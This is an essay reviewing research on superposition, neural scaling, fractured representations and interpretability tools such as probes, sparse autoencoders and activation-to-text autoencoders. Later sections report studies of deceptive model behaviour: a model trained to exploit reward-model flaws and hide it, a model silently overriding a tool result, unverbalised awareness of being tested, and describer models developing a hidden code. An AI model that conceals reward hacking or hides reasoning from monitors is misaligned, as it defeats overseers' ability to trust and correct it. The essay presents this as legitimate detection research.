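As a language model grows, its loss, a measure of its errors, falls smoothly, following a power law. Researchers call this pattern a neural scaling law. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) argues that superposition explains much of it.

They used a toy model close to the one from 2022, but made some features much more common than others. They controlled the amount of superposition through weight decay. Strong weight decay left the network with only the most common features, while a reversed version, which pushed every feature's vector towards length 1, made it keep nearly all of them.

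With little superposition, the error came from the features the network had dropped, so the rate of improvement depended on the data. If the frequency of the *i*th most common feature is proportional to 1/*i*<sup>1.2</sup>, the loss in the ideal case is proportional to 1/*d*<sup>0.2</sup>, so doubling the width *d* reduces the loss by only 13%.

With strong superposition, the error came from overlaps between feature directions. In a network of width *d*, the average squared overlap among many well-spread directions is about 1/*d*. The loss was also about 1/*d*, so doubling the width halved it. This relationship held for a wide range of feature frequencies and failed only when a few features were far more common than the rest. At the same width, the networks with more superposition also had lower loss.

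To compare this with real systems, Liu and colleagues examined four families of language models, ranging from about 100 million to 70 billion weights. They treated each token as a feature and looked at the language-model head, the final set of weights, which scores every possible next token. This head fits more than 50,000 tokens into at most a few thousand dimensions. The average squared overlap between tokens fell roughly as 1/*d*. After they subtracted a constant for the part of the loss that does not depend on size, the remaining loss fell as 1/*d*<sup>0.91</sup>, with an uncertainty of 0.04 in the exponent.

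That is close to the prediction, but several mechanisms could produce an exponent near 1. Shi and colleagues point out that the measurements cover only the head and use tokens as a stand-in for the model's internal features. The layers before the head also contribute to the loss, and Liu and colleagues assume that this contribution shrinks at a similar rate. A more direct test would be to change the amount of superposition inside a language model and see whether the loss changes with it, but nobody in this work did that.

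Weight decay seems to suppress superposition in Liu and colleagues' study but encourage a form of it in Prieto and colleagues' study, probably because the data differed. Liu and colleagues' features occurred independently, so a feature with a very short direction was lost. In ordinary text, other words can help to reconstruct such a feature.

Liu and colleagues recommend encouraging superposition so that small models can match larger ones. If they are right, a network without superposition would be easier to interpret but would have a higher loss at the same width. That supports a trade-off between interpretability and capability, but only at a fixed width, so a designer who can add neurons may avoid it.

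### Computing with shared neurons

Besides storing features and reading them back, a network has to derive new ones, for example by combining "is a bank holiday" with "is a train" to conclude that the timetable is different. This is much harder when features share neurons.

Elhage and colleagues trained a network to output the absolute value of each of its inputs, so that −0.4 became 0.4. Without sharing, each input needs two neurons, one for positive values and one for negative values, so the network's 40 neurons could handle only 20 of its 100 inputs. When inputs were rarely active, the network handled more than 20 by sharing neurons, and when they were active one time in a thousand, every neuron was highly polysemantic.

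They traced one of the tricks. Suppose a neuron serves inputs A and B. It receives A with a weight of 2 and B with a weight of −½, and sends its activation to A's output with a weight of ½ and to B's output with a weight of 2. The weights multiply to the correct size for each input's own output, but A leaks into B's output at four times its size, while B leaks into A's output at only a quarter. A second neuron strongly suppresses B's output whenever A leaks into it, and the cut-off at zero removes what is left. Anyone who examined only one of these neurons would misunderstand it.

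In *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, Hänni and colleagues (2024) designed a more general scheme by hand. Their network takes many yes-or-no inputs and works out, for every pair, whether both are on. With one neuron per pair, 1,000 inputs would require 499,500 neurons. Instead, each neuron in their design connects to a random subset of inputs and becomes active if at least two of them are on. To check a given pair, a later unit averages all the neurons that are connected to both members. Other inputs sometimes activate those neurons too, but the average is still accurate if few inputs are on. Someone who knows the wiring can therefore read every answer, even though no neuron has a role that can be interpreted on its own.

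The saving is real, but networks may have to be very large to achieve it. One of the formulas for the number of neurons includes the eighth power of a logarithm, and Shi and colleagues calculate that this factor alone is about 25 billion for a million inputs.

*On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) argues that the number of features a layer can store may grow exponentially with its width, but the number it can compute grows much more slowly. Suppose a design must be able to produce *N* different outputs in any order, depending on its weights. There are *N*! orders, so the weights must hold about *N* log *N* bits of information to specify one. A network with a fixed number of layers of *d* neurons has on the order of *d*² weights. If each weight holds a fixed number of bits, *N* can grow only about as fast as *d*²/log *d*. This limit applies to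 a design that must handle every order, and a network built for one regular task may do better. But it suggests that the number of weights, as well as the number of neurons, limits how many arbitrary facts a network can handle, because such facts have no pattern to exploit.

Training does not always find a shared solution even when one exists. Shi and colleagues describe a dispute over networks with 50 neurons that had to apply the cut-off at zero to each of 100 inputs. In 2025, Braun and colleagues trained such a network and found that it had a lower loss than a network that handles 50 inputs perfectly and ignores the rest, which they took as evidence of computation in superposition. In 2026, Bhagat and colleagues showed that the set-up had accidentally mixed the inputs in the target, and that the advantage disappeared when they removed the mixing.

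Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim then trained networks on the clean version. With the usual squared error, the network did ignore half of the inputs. When they instead raised the errors to the fourth power, which penalizes one large error much more than several small ones, the network shared neurons among inputs. Each input used five to seven neurons, and each neuron served ten to twelve inputs. So the amount of sharing also depends on the loss, which an engineer chooses.

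### Would more neurons help?

If lack of room causes the sharing, adding neurons should reduce it. Kong, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Expand Neurons, Not Parameters*, tested this without adding weights. Their task had eight groups of four inputs, and the network had to answer yes if all four inputs in any group were on. With eight hidden neurons, the network was 78.7% accurate. They then split each neuron in two, divided its connections between the halves, fixed the missing connections at zero, and continued training. Accuracy rose to 88.7% when they divided the connections at random and to 99.4% when they kept each group's inputs together. The neurons also became more specialised.

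With eight original neurons, the benefit levelled off beyond about 16 groups. But where the benefit applies, the change made the network both tidier and more accurate, which is encouraging for anyone who wants readable networks. The trade-off that Liu and colleagues describe is not inevitable if a designer can spread the same number of weights over more neurons.

Elhage and colleagues predicted something similar for mixture-of-experts models. These models divide their neurons into blocks, called experts, and run only a few blocks for each token, so they can have many more neurons for the same amount of computation. Rare features could then have their own neurons, which would use no computation for most tokens.

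Later work supports the prediction. Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025), in *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, found that models running a smaller share of their experts have neurons closer to having one feature each. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) tested how well a single neuron detects a given concept in language models. The best neuron in the experts was often nearly perfect, while neurons in ordinary models did much worse. Mixture-of-experts models differ from ordinary ones in both how they route tokens and how many neurons they have, so the comparison does not show that the number of neurons alone made the difference.

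### Sharing when there is room to spare

Some neurons are polysemantic even when the network has enough neurons to give each feature its own. A network with two features and two neurons could assign one feature to each neuron, or it could rotate both feature directions by 45 degrees so that each neuron responds to both features. The directions are still perpendicular after the rotation, so the features don't interfere and no information is lost. If the next layer's weights rotate to match, the output and the loss stay the same, so minimizing the loss doesn't favor one feature per neuron. Adding neurons would not change this, because a larger space can be rotated just as freely.

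A function that acts on each neuron separately, such as a cut-off at zero, does treat the two versions differently. *The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025) investigates this with artificial activation functions whose preferred axes an experimenter can rotate. *Emergence of Quantised Representations Isolated to Anisotropic Functions* (2025) reports that the representations tended to line up with those axes. Such functions pull representations towards individual neurons as a side effect, not because training rewards legibility. Some important parts of a language model lack this pull. The residual stream, the running total that each layer reads from and adds to, has no such function, so there is little reason to expect its individual numbers to mean anything.

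Random starting weights can also make one neuron represent two features. Before training, each feature affects some neurons more than others, and training tends to strengthen the effects that are already strongest. If two features start strongest in the same neuron, both may stay there. Shi and colleagues describe work by Lecomte and colleagues from 2024 that shows this in simplified networks with enough neurons for every feature. Noise during training, or a penalty that favours few active neurons, kept the features together. *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (2024), a review, adds that a constant fraction of these initial collisions produces polysemantic neurons.

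More neurons make such collisions rarer, but only slowly. If 1,000 features each start in a random one of 1,000 neurons, about 500 pairs of features collide. With 10,000 neurons, about 50 pairs collide. It takes about 500,000 neurons to bring the expected number below one because there are so many possible pairs, which is also why a group of 23 people probably includes two with the same birthday.

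Redundancy may also be a cause. Some training methods switch off random neurons at each step, and a feature spread over several neurons can survive this. Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, discuss this kind of explanation alongside rotation and lack of room, and adopt lack of room as their working hypothesis. Adding neurons would not remove the benefit of redundancy, and features might just spread over more of them.

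According to Shi and colleagues, nobody has measured how much each of these causes contributes in a trained model. Such a measurement would be useful because the remedies differ. Someone who discovers a rotation can reverse it exactly, giving every feature its own neuron. Reversing superposition is harder because it means estimating more directions than there are neurons. Sparse autoencoders attempt this, but their readings may still contain some interference.

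## Does training also break single concepts into disconnected pieces?

More neurons can reduce superposition, but they would not help a network that has learned the same thing twice. Kumar and colleagues hypothesize that gradient descent towards a fixed goal often produces this duplication and also entangles unrelated concepts. They call the result a fractured entangled representation. In the opposite, a unified factored representation, each concept has one mechanism and unrelated concepts can change independently. Their main evidence comes from very small networks that each draw a single picture.

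### Networks that draw one picture

Each network takes the position of a pixel (its two coordinates and its distance from the centre) and returns that pixel's hue, saturation and brightness. Running the network once for every position produces the whole picture. Each hidden unit also has one activation for every position, so a researcher can display its activations as a picture. A page of these small pictures shows everything that the hidden units compute. Nobody could do this for a language model, because it has far too many possible inputs.

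Suppose such a network has to draw two eyes, one at *x* = −0.5 and the other at *x* = 0.5. One hidden unit could apply a bell-shaped function to *x*, which gives the same value for *x* and −*x*. A later unit that uses this value to draw one eye also draws the other. Instead, two separate groups of units could draw one eye each. Both networks produce the same picture, but a single change moves both eyes in the first network and only one in the second. The second representation is fractured, which only causes problems when someone wants to change the picture.

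The tidy networks in the comparison came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures. A visitor saw 15 pictures and picked favourites, and the program made a new generation by randomly altering or combining the networks that drew them. The networks started small and occasionally gained units or connections. Visitors could publish a picture for others to continue breeding, and nobody set an overall target. Most networks of this kind draw meaningless blobs, but visitors found thousands of interesting pictures, including a skull, a butterfly and an apple.

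Kumar and colleagues rewrote the networks behind these three pictures as conventional layered networks that perform exactly the same computation. They then gave each layered network new random weights and trained it by gradient descent to reproduce the picture.

### One skull, two representations

The trained network's skull looks the same as the evolved network's, but their hidden units differ. In the evolved network, left–right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and different units correspond to the overall shape, the eyes, the nose and the mouth. Only 24 of its units show a pattern that no earlier layer contains. In the trained network, 12 layers show irregular patches, and symmetry appears only in the output. The network trained on the butterfly draws the left and right wings separately.

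Next, the researchers varied one weight at a time. In the evolved skull, one weight changes the height of the mouth and another makes the skull wink. In the evolved apple, a single weight swings the stem from side to side. Varying weights in the trained skull produces distortions that almost always break the symmetry. Some weights in the trained apple control its size, but they also alter the stem.

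A simple rotation can hide tidy features, so the trained network might have been orderly along other directions. Kumar and colleagues checked this with principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which activations vary most. It revealed slightly more order, but far less than in the evolved network. They also varied groups of weights in random directions, which should favour neither network, and again only the evolved skull changed in meaningful ways. Networks whose units all used a cut-off at zero were just as disorganised. These checks make a hidden rotation unlikely, though they can't rule out every other recoding of the activations.

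Kumar and colleagues think that the order of learning explains much of the difference. Symmetry appeared in the skull's ancestors between steps 20 and 36, before any of them looked like a skull, and later changes built on it. Gradient descent fitted the finished picture directly, learning both sides at once. The researchers suspect that something similar happens when a language model learns arithmetic and calculus at the same time. Calculus requires some arithmetic, and if the model's general arithmetic isn't good enough yet, training may produce a separate version of arithmetic for calculus.

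### Fracture without a shortage of room

Kumar and colleagues suggest that superposition and polysemantic neurons are probably consequences of fractured and entangled circuitry. The toy models of superposition count against this as a general explanation. A shortage of dimensions was enough to cause superposition in the network that stored five features as a pentagon, and that network had one direction for each feature, with no duplication. The skull network, by contrast, had enough room for a tidy representation, because its architecture could hold the evolved solution exactly, but training did not find one.

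Adding neurons could reduce superposition but make fracture more likely. In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) argue that as a network grows wider, or deeper than its task requires, solutions built from reusable parts make up a smaller share of all low-error solutions. But the argument rests mostly on counting solutions, and gradient descent does not choose among them at random. Kong and colleagues got tidier networks by adding neurons, although they kept the number of weights fixed.

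### Why equal performance does not settle the matter

Networks with the same outputs can have very different hidden units. Rotating a layer's features leaves the outputs unchanged if the next layer's weights rotate to match, and much more drastic changes can cancel out in the same way. If a two-layer network without cut-offs has weight matrices *W*<sub>1</sub> and *W*<sub>2</sub>, its output for input *x* is *W*<sub>2</sub>*W*<sub>1</sub>*x*. For any invertible matrix *Q*, replacing them with *QW*<sub>1</sub> and *W*<sub>2</sub>*Q*<sup>−1</sup> leaves every output unchanged.

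Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, worked out all the solutions for such networks and found that the hidden representations can be almost arbitrary. In one network that had learned a hierarchy of items, they chose weights that arranged the items' hidden representations in the shape of an elephant, and the network still gave the right answers. Requiring a network to perform well on new inputs or to resist noise in its inputs doesn't rule out such arrangements. Requiring the weights to be as small as possible, or the network to tolerate random changes to its weights, does rule them out, because the training data then determine which items have similar representations.

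The elephant example shows what is possible, but not what training produces. Huang and Rajan (2026), in *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy Across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, studied thousands of networks trained on memory and decision tasks and found that networks with equal performance can have very different internal solutions. By contrast, *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis* (2025) describes a simplified model in which the networks' representations align perfectly. But even networks that agree could all be fractured in the same way.

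Freeborn (2026), in *Why Unification Is Conditional in Deep Learning*, gives three reasons to expect patchwork solutions by default. They are plentiful, since a large network can fit even random labels. Gradient descent tends to find them first, because it makes small corrections, and fixing one group of examples is easier than finding one rule for all of them. They are also stable, because once every training answer is right, the error does little to change how the network is organised. Freeborn expects unified solutions mainly when something strongly favours simplicity and the subject follows a simple rule.

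Freeborn's main example is grokking, in which a network suddenly starts to answer new examples correctly long after it has learned its training examples. Networks trained on modular addition, where the answer is the remainder after dividing the sum by a fixed number, first memorise the training sums. Eventually they switch to a single procedure, based on rotations, that works for every pair of numbers. He says that weight decay forces this switch and that without it the network would keep memorising indefinitely.

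### Rewarding regular representations

That last claim is too strong. In *Are UFOs Real?*, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026) trained eight networks on modular division without weight decay or any other pressure towards simplicity. All eight eventually generalised, though the median network needed 1,255,000 steps, so the patchwork wasn't permanent, at least on this task. This is probably because the standard loss keeps falling as a network becomes more confident, so the weights never quite stop changing.

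Sheppard and colleagues then tried to speed up the change by penalising irregular representations directly. They trained a second network, which they call a unified factored organizer, alongside the first. It is an autoencoder, a network that squeezes its input through a narrow layer, here usually just two numbers, and tries to reconstruct it. The first network minimises

total loss = task loss + λ × reconstruction error,

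where λ sets the strength of the penalty. If a network has memorised its examples one by one, their activations should have little in common, and the autoencoder will reconstruct them badly. The researchers rescaled the activations so that the network couldn't reduce the penalty just by shrinking them. They also let the autoencoder learn only from the activations it already reconstructed best, because otherwise it might adapt to the irregular ones and weaken the pressure on them.

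On the Picbreeder butterfly, the penalty produced hidden units with more symmetry and clearer shapes. The results varied with the random starting weights, and the networks drew the butterfly's small body slightly less accurately. One version also had many redundant units with regular patterns, which is a weakness if the aim is one mechanism per concept. The penalty discourages irregularity, which may often accompany fracture, but it does not directly discourage duplication, because an autoencoder can easily compress two copies of a regular mechanism.

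Modular division gave a clearer measure of success. In division modulo 97, 5 divided by 2 is 51, because 2 × 51 is 102, which leaves a remainder of 5 when divided by 97. The researchers trained a small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, on half of the 9,312 such problems and recorded when it got at least 99% of the other half right. The penalty worked best when applied to attention, the numbers that set how much the network draws on each earlier token. The table gives the median number of training steps needed to reach 99% over eight runs.

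| | No autoencoder | Compressing each attention link across problems | Compressing a layer's attention links for each problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| With weight decay | 98,000 | 8,000 | 13,000 |
| Without weight decay | 1,255,000 | 11,000 | 16,000 |

The fastest version therefore needed about 12 times fewer steps with weight decay and 114 times fewer without it. Without weight decay, however, two of its eight runs had not generalised after 4 million steps. The version in the last column was slower but generalised in every run. Part of its benefit came from having a narrow layer. With weight decay, an autoencoder frozen at its random starting values still reduced the median from 98,000 steps to 33,000. Each step also takes more computation than usual, so computing time would fall by less than the number of steps.

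These experiments show that a penalty on irregular activity can make a network generalise much sooner, but they do not show how many separate mechanisms the network had before or after. The task also suits the method, because one rule covers every problem. A language model has to learn many unrelated rules and many facts that follow no rule, and a strong push towards compression might damage some of them. Sheppard and colleagues have not tried the method on a large model. The fastest version needs a fixed slot for every possible input, so in its present form it could not work on ordinary text.

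### How much do the pictures prove?

The comparison between evolved and trained networks was uneven, because Picbreeder's visitors could follow whatever looked promising, while gradient descent had to reproduce a picture that someone else had already found. A 2011 experiment cited by Kumar and colleagues suggests that the fixed target matters more than gradient descent does. When researchers used Picbreeder's evolutionary algorithm to reproduce its pictures, the resulting networks had many more units and connections than the originals. Larger size only weakly suggests fracture, but Kumar and colleagues accept that evolution with a fixed goal may also produce it.

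The single-weight tests also favour the evolved networks. Every Picbreeder generation altered weights at random, and a line of pictures survived only if people liked some of the results. Breeding therefore selected for networks that change gracefully when their weights change, which is what the tests measure. Gradient descent did not select for this. Braun and colleagues found that tolerance of random weight changes forces a network's representations to reflect its task, so selection for tolerance might explain part of the difference, independently of the order of learning.

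Another problem is that judging by eye is subjective. Kumar and colleagues chose the examples they printed, though they tried to show both kinds of network at their best and published the full set. Do and colleagues replaced the human judge with a vision-language model, which can answer questions about images. They changed each non-zero weight slightly, asked the model whether the picture still showed a skull (or a butterfly, or an apple), and scored each network by the share of weights that passed. This is less subjective but still imperfect, because a weight also passes if changing it has no visible effect.

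Do and colleagues found some order in gradient-trained networks when they repeatedly removed one of each pair of near-identical units and retrained the rest. In the skull network, this reduced 5,477 weights to 343 and left more symmetrical patterns. Three standard pruning methods, used to reach the same size, scored zero on all three pictures. Gradient descent had apparently learned some reusable structure that redundant units had hidden. Their method also found partial structure in pictures from outside Picbreeder, though the results were weaker for natural scenes. This makes it less likely that the effect depends on the three hand-picked images.

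The networks' size is a more serious limitation. A network that draws one skull sees every pixel during training and never has to handle a new case, so it gains nothing from learning that skulls are symmetrical. Language models have to handle sentences they have never seen, and they have too few weights to treat every context separately, so duplicates use up weights they need for other things. Kumar and colleagues ask whether a network trained on thousands of skulls would start to use symmetry, but leave the question for future work. Do and colleagues trained one network on three different pictures and found that the tidy structure disappeared, but three unrelated pictures have much less in common than thousands of skulls.

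### Signs of fracture and unity in language models

Kumar and colleagues found that GPT-3, a language model from 2020, correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers all three times it was asked, but failed all three times with chickens, ducks and geese, although the numbers were the same. GPT-4 did not make this mistake. In 2025, OpenAI's image generator could add an extra thumb to a man's hand but not to an ape's. Kumar and colleagues infer that GPT-3 and the image generator each had separate mechanisms for what should be one skill.

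That inference is weak. A model with a single mechanism for addition would also fail if it misread one of the numbers in the sentence about birds. Likewise, an image generator might have one way of adding thumbs but be bad at drawing apes' hands. Success doesn't show that a concept is intact either, since the network trained to draw the skull had a fractured representation but drew it almost perfectly. Sheppard and colleagues cite a finding that GPT-5 followed instructions 18.3% less well after changes to a prompt that did not affect its meaning. This shows that the model was brittle, but fracture is only one possible cause.

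Studies of models' internal workings provide better evidence. A network trained on moves from the board game Othello learned many narrow rules, such as how to update three particular squares after a move to a particular fourth, whereas a player would use one rule for the whole board. But the network also tracked the state of the board, which was not in its training data, and Freeborn cites this as evidence of real structure. The network seems to have represented the position in a fairly unified way but updated it with a fractured set of rules.

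The evidence from arithmetic is similarly mixed. Networks trained only on modular addition can learn a single procedure, but language models often rely on collections of rules that each work for a certain range of numbers. Anthropic's Claude, for example, added 36 and 59 partly by estimating the size of the answer. People also combine estimates with exact methods, so this is not necessarily a sign of fracture, though having separate estimators for prices and for ages would be.

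Sheppard and colleagues also point to evidence of unity, since researchers have found orderly geometric arrangements in language models for counting, days of the week and colours. They suggest that models may have unified representations of subjects that are common in the training data and fractured ones of rarer subjects. However, an orderly arrangement of weekdays does not show that a model uses it whenever weekdays matter, because the model could have other, separate representations of them.

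A more direct test would be to alter the mechanism a model uses to count bricks and see whether its apple counting changes in the same way. If it does, the two tasks share a mechanism. If only brick counting changes, the model has at least two counting mechanisms.

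## How much of a trained network can be read today?

Researchers have to find the mechanism a model uses to count bricks before they can alter it. Interpretability is the study of the insides of trained networks. Some of its tools check for a property the researcher chose in advance. Others produce a list, diagram or written description of whatever the network is representing.

### Probes

A probe is a small classifier trained on a network's activations. To build one that detects French, a researcher runs the network on a mix of French and English sentences, records the activations *h* at one layer for each one, and fits weights *w* and a bias *b* so that the score *w* · *h* + *b* is positive for French and negative for English. Training the probe doesn't change the network. If the probe also works on new sentences, *w* is an estimate of the direction in which the network represents French.

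Probes can detect much subtler properties. In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, trained one on simple examples of honest and dishonest behaviour by Llama 3.3 70B, an open language model. They then tested it on harder cases, such as the model concealing insider trading. With a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary conversations, the probe caught 95–99% of the deceptive answers. Even so, false alarms could far outnumber correct ones if deception is rare. If one conversation in 10,000 were deceptive, a million conversations would include 100 deceptive ones and about 10,000 false alarms.

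A successful probe shows that information is present, but not that the network uses it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) describes how probes, sparse autoencoders and even causal analyses can give plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. The title refers to an experiment in which a standard analysis of brain scans found signs of social emotion in a dead salmon. Probes can succeed on a random network because it still passes on a scrambled version of its input, and a probe can often unscramble part of it. One safeguard that takes little computation is to train the same probe on an untrained copy of the network and see how much worse it does.

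### Sparse autoencoders

A probe finds only what someone thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder tries to find features without labels, by rewriting each activation vector *x* as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary. One set of weights calculates how active each entry is, *f<sub>i</sub>*, which is never negative. The rewritten vector is then

*x′* = *b* + Σ *f<sub>i</sub>* *d<sub>i</sub>*,

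where *d<sub>i</sub>* is the entry's direction, of length 1, and *b* is a constant. In the classic version, training minimises

L = |*x* − *x′*|² + λ Σ *f<sub>i</sub>*.

The first term penalises errors in the rewritten vector. The second penalises activity, which keeps most entries at zero for any one input. λ sets the balance between the two. Without the second term, such a large dictionary could copy the activations without revealing anything about them. Researchers add the second term because they expect sparse descriptions to be easier to interpret, according to *Methodological disaster zone*, a critique on a Stanford University website.

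One of the method's best-known successes came from an exercise that Marks and colleagues published in 2025. They trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model from the AI company Anthropic, to exploit flaws in the program that scored its answers during training, and to hide that it was doing so. The model learned about these supposed flaws, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate, from documents describing a fictional Oxford study. Three of the four teams that investigated the model uncovered its hidden objective, using sparse autoencoders among other methods.

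That success may have depended on the autoencoder's training data. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI agents later attempted the same investigation. They could succeed with an autoencoder trained on the made-up documents but failed with one trained on text that excluded those documents. The autoencoder may therefore have worked partly as a search engine for incriminating text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the exercise with an autoencoder trained on generic text. It had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for the idea of exploiting the scoring program, and it did not reliably improve the agents' success rate.

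The dictionary also leaves part of the activations unexplained. Researchers can measure how much this matters by feeding the rewritten activations to the rest of the model. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024) estimated that doing this at a single layer, with the best autoencoders of the time, made a language model predict only about as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, replied that the conversion to computing power is hard to make accurately. Whatever the exact figure, the dictionary was missing something important, and nobody could tell what it was by looking at the dictionary.

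The entries themselves depend on the method. Suppose a layer represents "animal" and "dog" along perpendicular directions, each with strength 1 when a dog appears, and λ is 0.2. The lowest possible loss for a dog is 0.38 if each direction has its own entry. A spare entry that points halfway between the two directions can represent both by itself with a loss of 0.27. Training therefore favours a "dog" entry that already includes being an animal, and the "animal" entry stays inactive for dogs. Someone reading the "animal" entry might conclude that the network doesn't class dogs as animals.

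A larger dictionary has more entries, so it can also have separate entries for cats, horses and individual breeds. The number of features therefore depends partly on the dictionary size the researcher chooses. Which features an autoencoder finds also depends on its random starting weights. Paulo and Belrose reported in 2025 that autoencoders with 131,000 entries, trained on the same activations from different starting weights, shared only about 30% of their features.

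The features are also not clearly better than the alternatives for practical work. *Methodological disaster zone* points out that sparse autoencoders did worse than simple baselines on AxBench, a set of tests for detecting concepts and steering models with them. When researchers already know what they want to find and have labelled examples, a probe is usually the better choice.

### Tracing a circuit

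Circuit tracing tries to show how one feature leads to another, which a list of features does not show. It covers one prompt at a time. Researchers first train sparse features to reproduce the output of the neurons in each layer, so that the features can replace the neurons. They then run the prompt and add a correction wherever the features' output differs from the neurons' output. They also hold the model's attention to earlier tokens fixed. One feature's direct influence on a later one is then its activation times a connection strength, as in the onion network. An attribution graph is a diagram of the strongest influences, from the words of the prompt to the answer.

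Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used such a graph to investigate why Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes ignored the results of its own tools. They gave the model an arithmetic problem whose answer is 491 and a tool rigged to return 492. The model answered 491 and did not mention the discrepancy. In the graph, features for numbers ending in 91 were active while the model was reading the problem, before it used the tool. When the model wrote its answer, it drew on both its own result and the tool's, but more strongly on its own.

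Many prompts do not produce such a clear explanation. Anthropic's researchers said in 2025 that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. In a small test model, the replacement features without corrections chose the same next token as the original model only about half the time. The corrections remove the mismatch, but they have no interpretation. Because the method takes the model's attention as given, it can show that the model relied on its own result but not why.

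### Turning activations into sentences

Features and graphs still need someone to interpret them, but newer tools produce words directly. The simplest return a list of single words. For example, the Jacobian lens applies one fixed matrix to a layer's activations and lists the concepts it finds there. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) improved this lens in *Circuits Updates*.

A natural language autoencoder describes a network's activations in whole paragraphs, using two models that start as copies of that network. The first receives a single activation vector, inserted where a word would normally go, and writes a description of it. The second reads only the description and tries to reproduce the vector. Both are trained to make the squared difference between the original and the reconstruction small. Minsky guessed that the brain does something similar, with one part learning to model another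 from outside.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' autoencoders explained 60–80% of the variation between activation vectors. Always guessing the average activation would explain none of it, and a perfect reconstruction would explain all of it. The researchers used one autoencoder to look for signs that Claude Opus 4.6 recognised a test without saying so. For each conversation, they generated descriptions at 50 random points in the model's response and flagged the conversation if any description referred to a test. They flagged more than 5% of conversations in 10 of 16 evaluations. In seven of those ten, the model never mentioned a test in its own words.

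With 50 chances per conversation, an error at one point in a thousand would flag about 5% of conversations by mistake, so comparison with ordinary use is essential. Among 50 ordinary coding sessions, the method flagged two, both about designing evaluations. Rewriting test questions to sound more realistic also tended to lower the rate. However, in a test of whether the model would resort to blackmail, the descriptions flagged fewer conversations than the model's own words did. The percentages are better for comparing tests than for estimating how often the model suspects it is being tested.

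The autoencoder also helped in the investigation where the generic sparse autoencoder had failed. Agents that could read its descriptions worked out that the model was exploiting known flaws in the scoring program, even without access to the training data. They were better at connecting the individual flaws to a common cause, though they did not find significantly more of them.

The main weakness of these descriptions is that some of their details are made up. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the passage did not mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that false claims about the input were common throughout training. Broad themes were more reliable than details, and claims that recurred at neighbouring tokens were more often true. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Chen, 2026) found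 that unsupported details became more common as training went on in several open models. Chen reduced the increase by training the describer on the whole range of activations that a description could fit, instead of on one best guess.

Descriptions can contain invented claims because training rewards them for being useful to the second model, whether or not they are true. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* (2026) tested this on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, by starting the training with deliberately wrong descriptions, such as calling a baking recipe a text about dogs. The resulting autoencoder reconstructed activations almost as well as a normal one, yet 99.3% of its statements were implausible. Its two halves had apparently learned a code in which the wrong words stood for the right ones. Even with a normal start, the share of plausible statements fell from 21% to 7.6% during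 training.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had checked for secret codes by paraphrasing their descriptions and translating them into French. This did little harm to the reconstructions, which rules out codes that depend on exact wording. But a code in which "dogs" consistently stood for baking would survive translation, because "chiens" would stand for baking too. Better evidence against such a code in the Claude models is that the descriptions mostly agreed with sparse autoencoder features and became more useful for predicting behaviour. A small model that learned from bad examples shows that good reconstruction cannot prove these descriptions right, though it does not show that they are wrong.

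Other translators answer specific questions. Researchers train them on cases with known answers or, as in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025), on the results of existing explanation methods. A question can prompt a plausible guess. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reworded the questions for their question-answering version, its scores changed by up to 10%.

### Are the neurons already readable?

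All of this effort assumes that the neurons are too tangled to read directly. Cammarata (2026), in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that this assumption is mostly wrong. He helped discover some of the original examples of polysemantic neurons, and he now thinks he and others misread them. On his account, the famous neuron that responded to both cats and cars was detecting a V shape they share. In the image classifier where he and his colleagues found these examples, almost no neurons in the last layer seemed interpretable. After he retrained it with modern architectural improvements, but with the same size and data, he judged 99–100% of that layer's neurons easy to interpret.

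For language models, he relies on a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open model. He treats each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate units, which he calls poles. He estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. In 2023, a project he had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure. He attributes much of the apparent mixing to neurons that branch out as they learn. For example, a neuron that detected the letter sequence "iy" came to detect "diy", and then the phrase "do it yourself", which does not contain that sequence.

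If this holds up, the claim that clean neurons are rare in large language models is wrong. But the 90% figure depends on what counts as one job and on how many weak activations the auditor includes, as Cammarata acknowledges. For example, a neuron that responds strongly to the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, so the label "Titanic" is a fair summary but wouldn't predict everything the neuron does. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) reports that Chris Potts of Stanford called the essay little more than a hunch, and that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the leading models' inner workings. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's can both be right, because knowing what most neurons respond to is a small part of knowing what they do together.

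Cammarata's colleagues have since published a more technical test on a mixture-of-experts model. For each token, they kept only the 320 most active of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts, and the loss rose by just 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need to stay within the same rise in loss. In the Gemma 3 family, the share needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold, so following a single prediction in the largest model means reading far more neurons.

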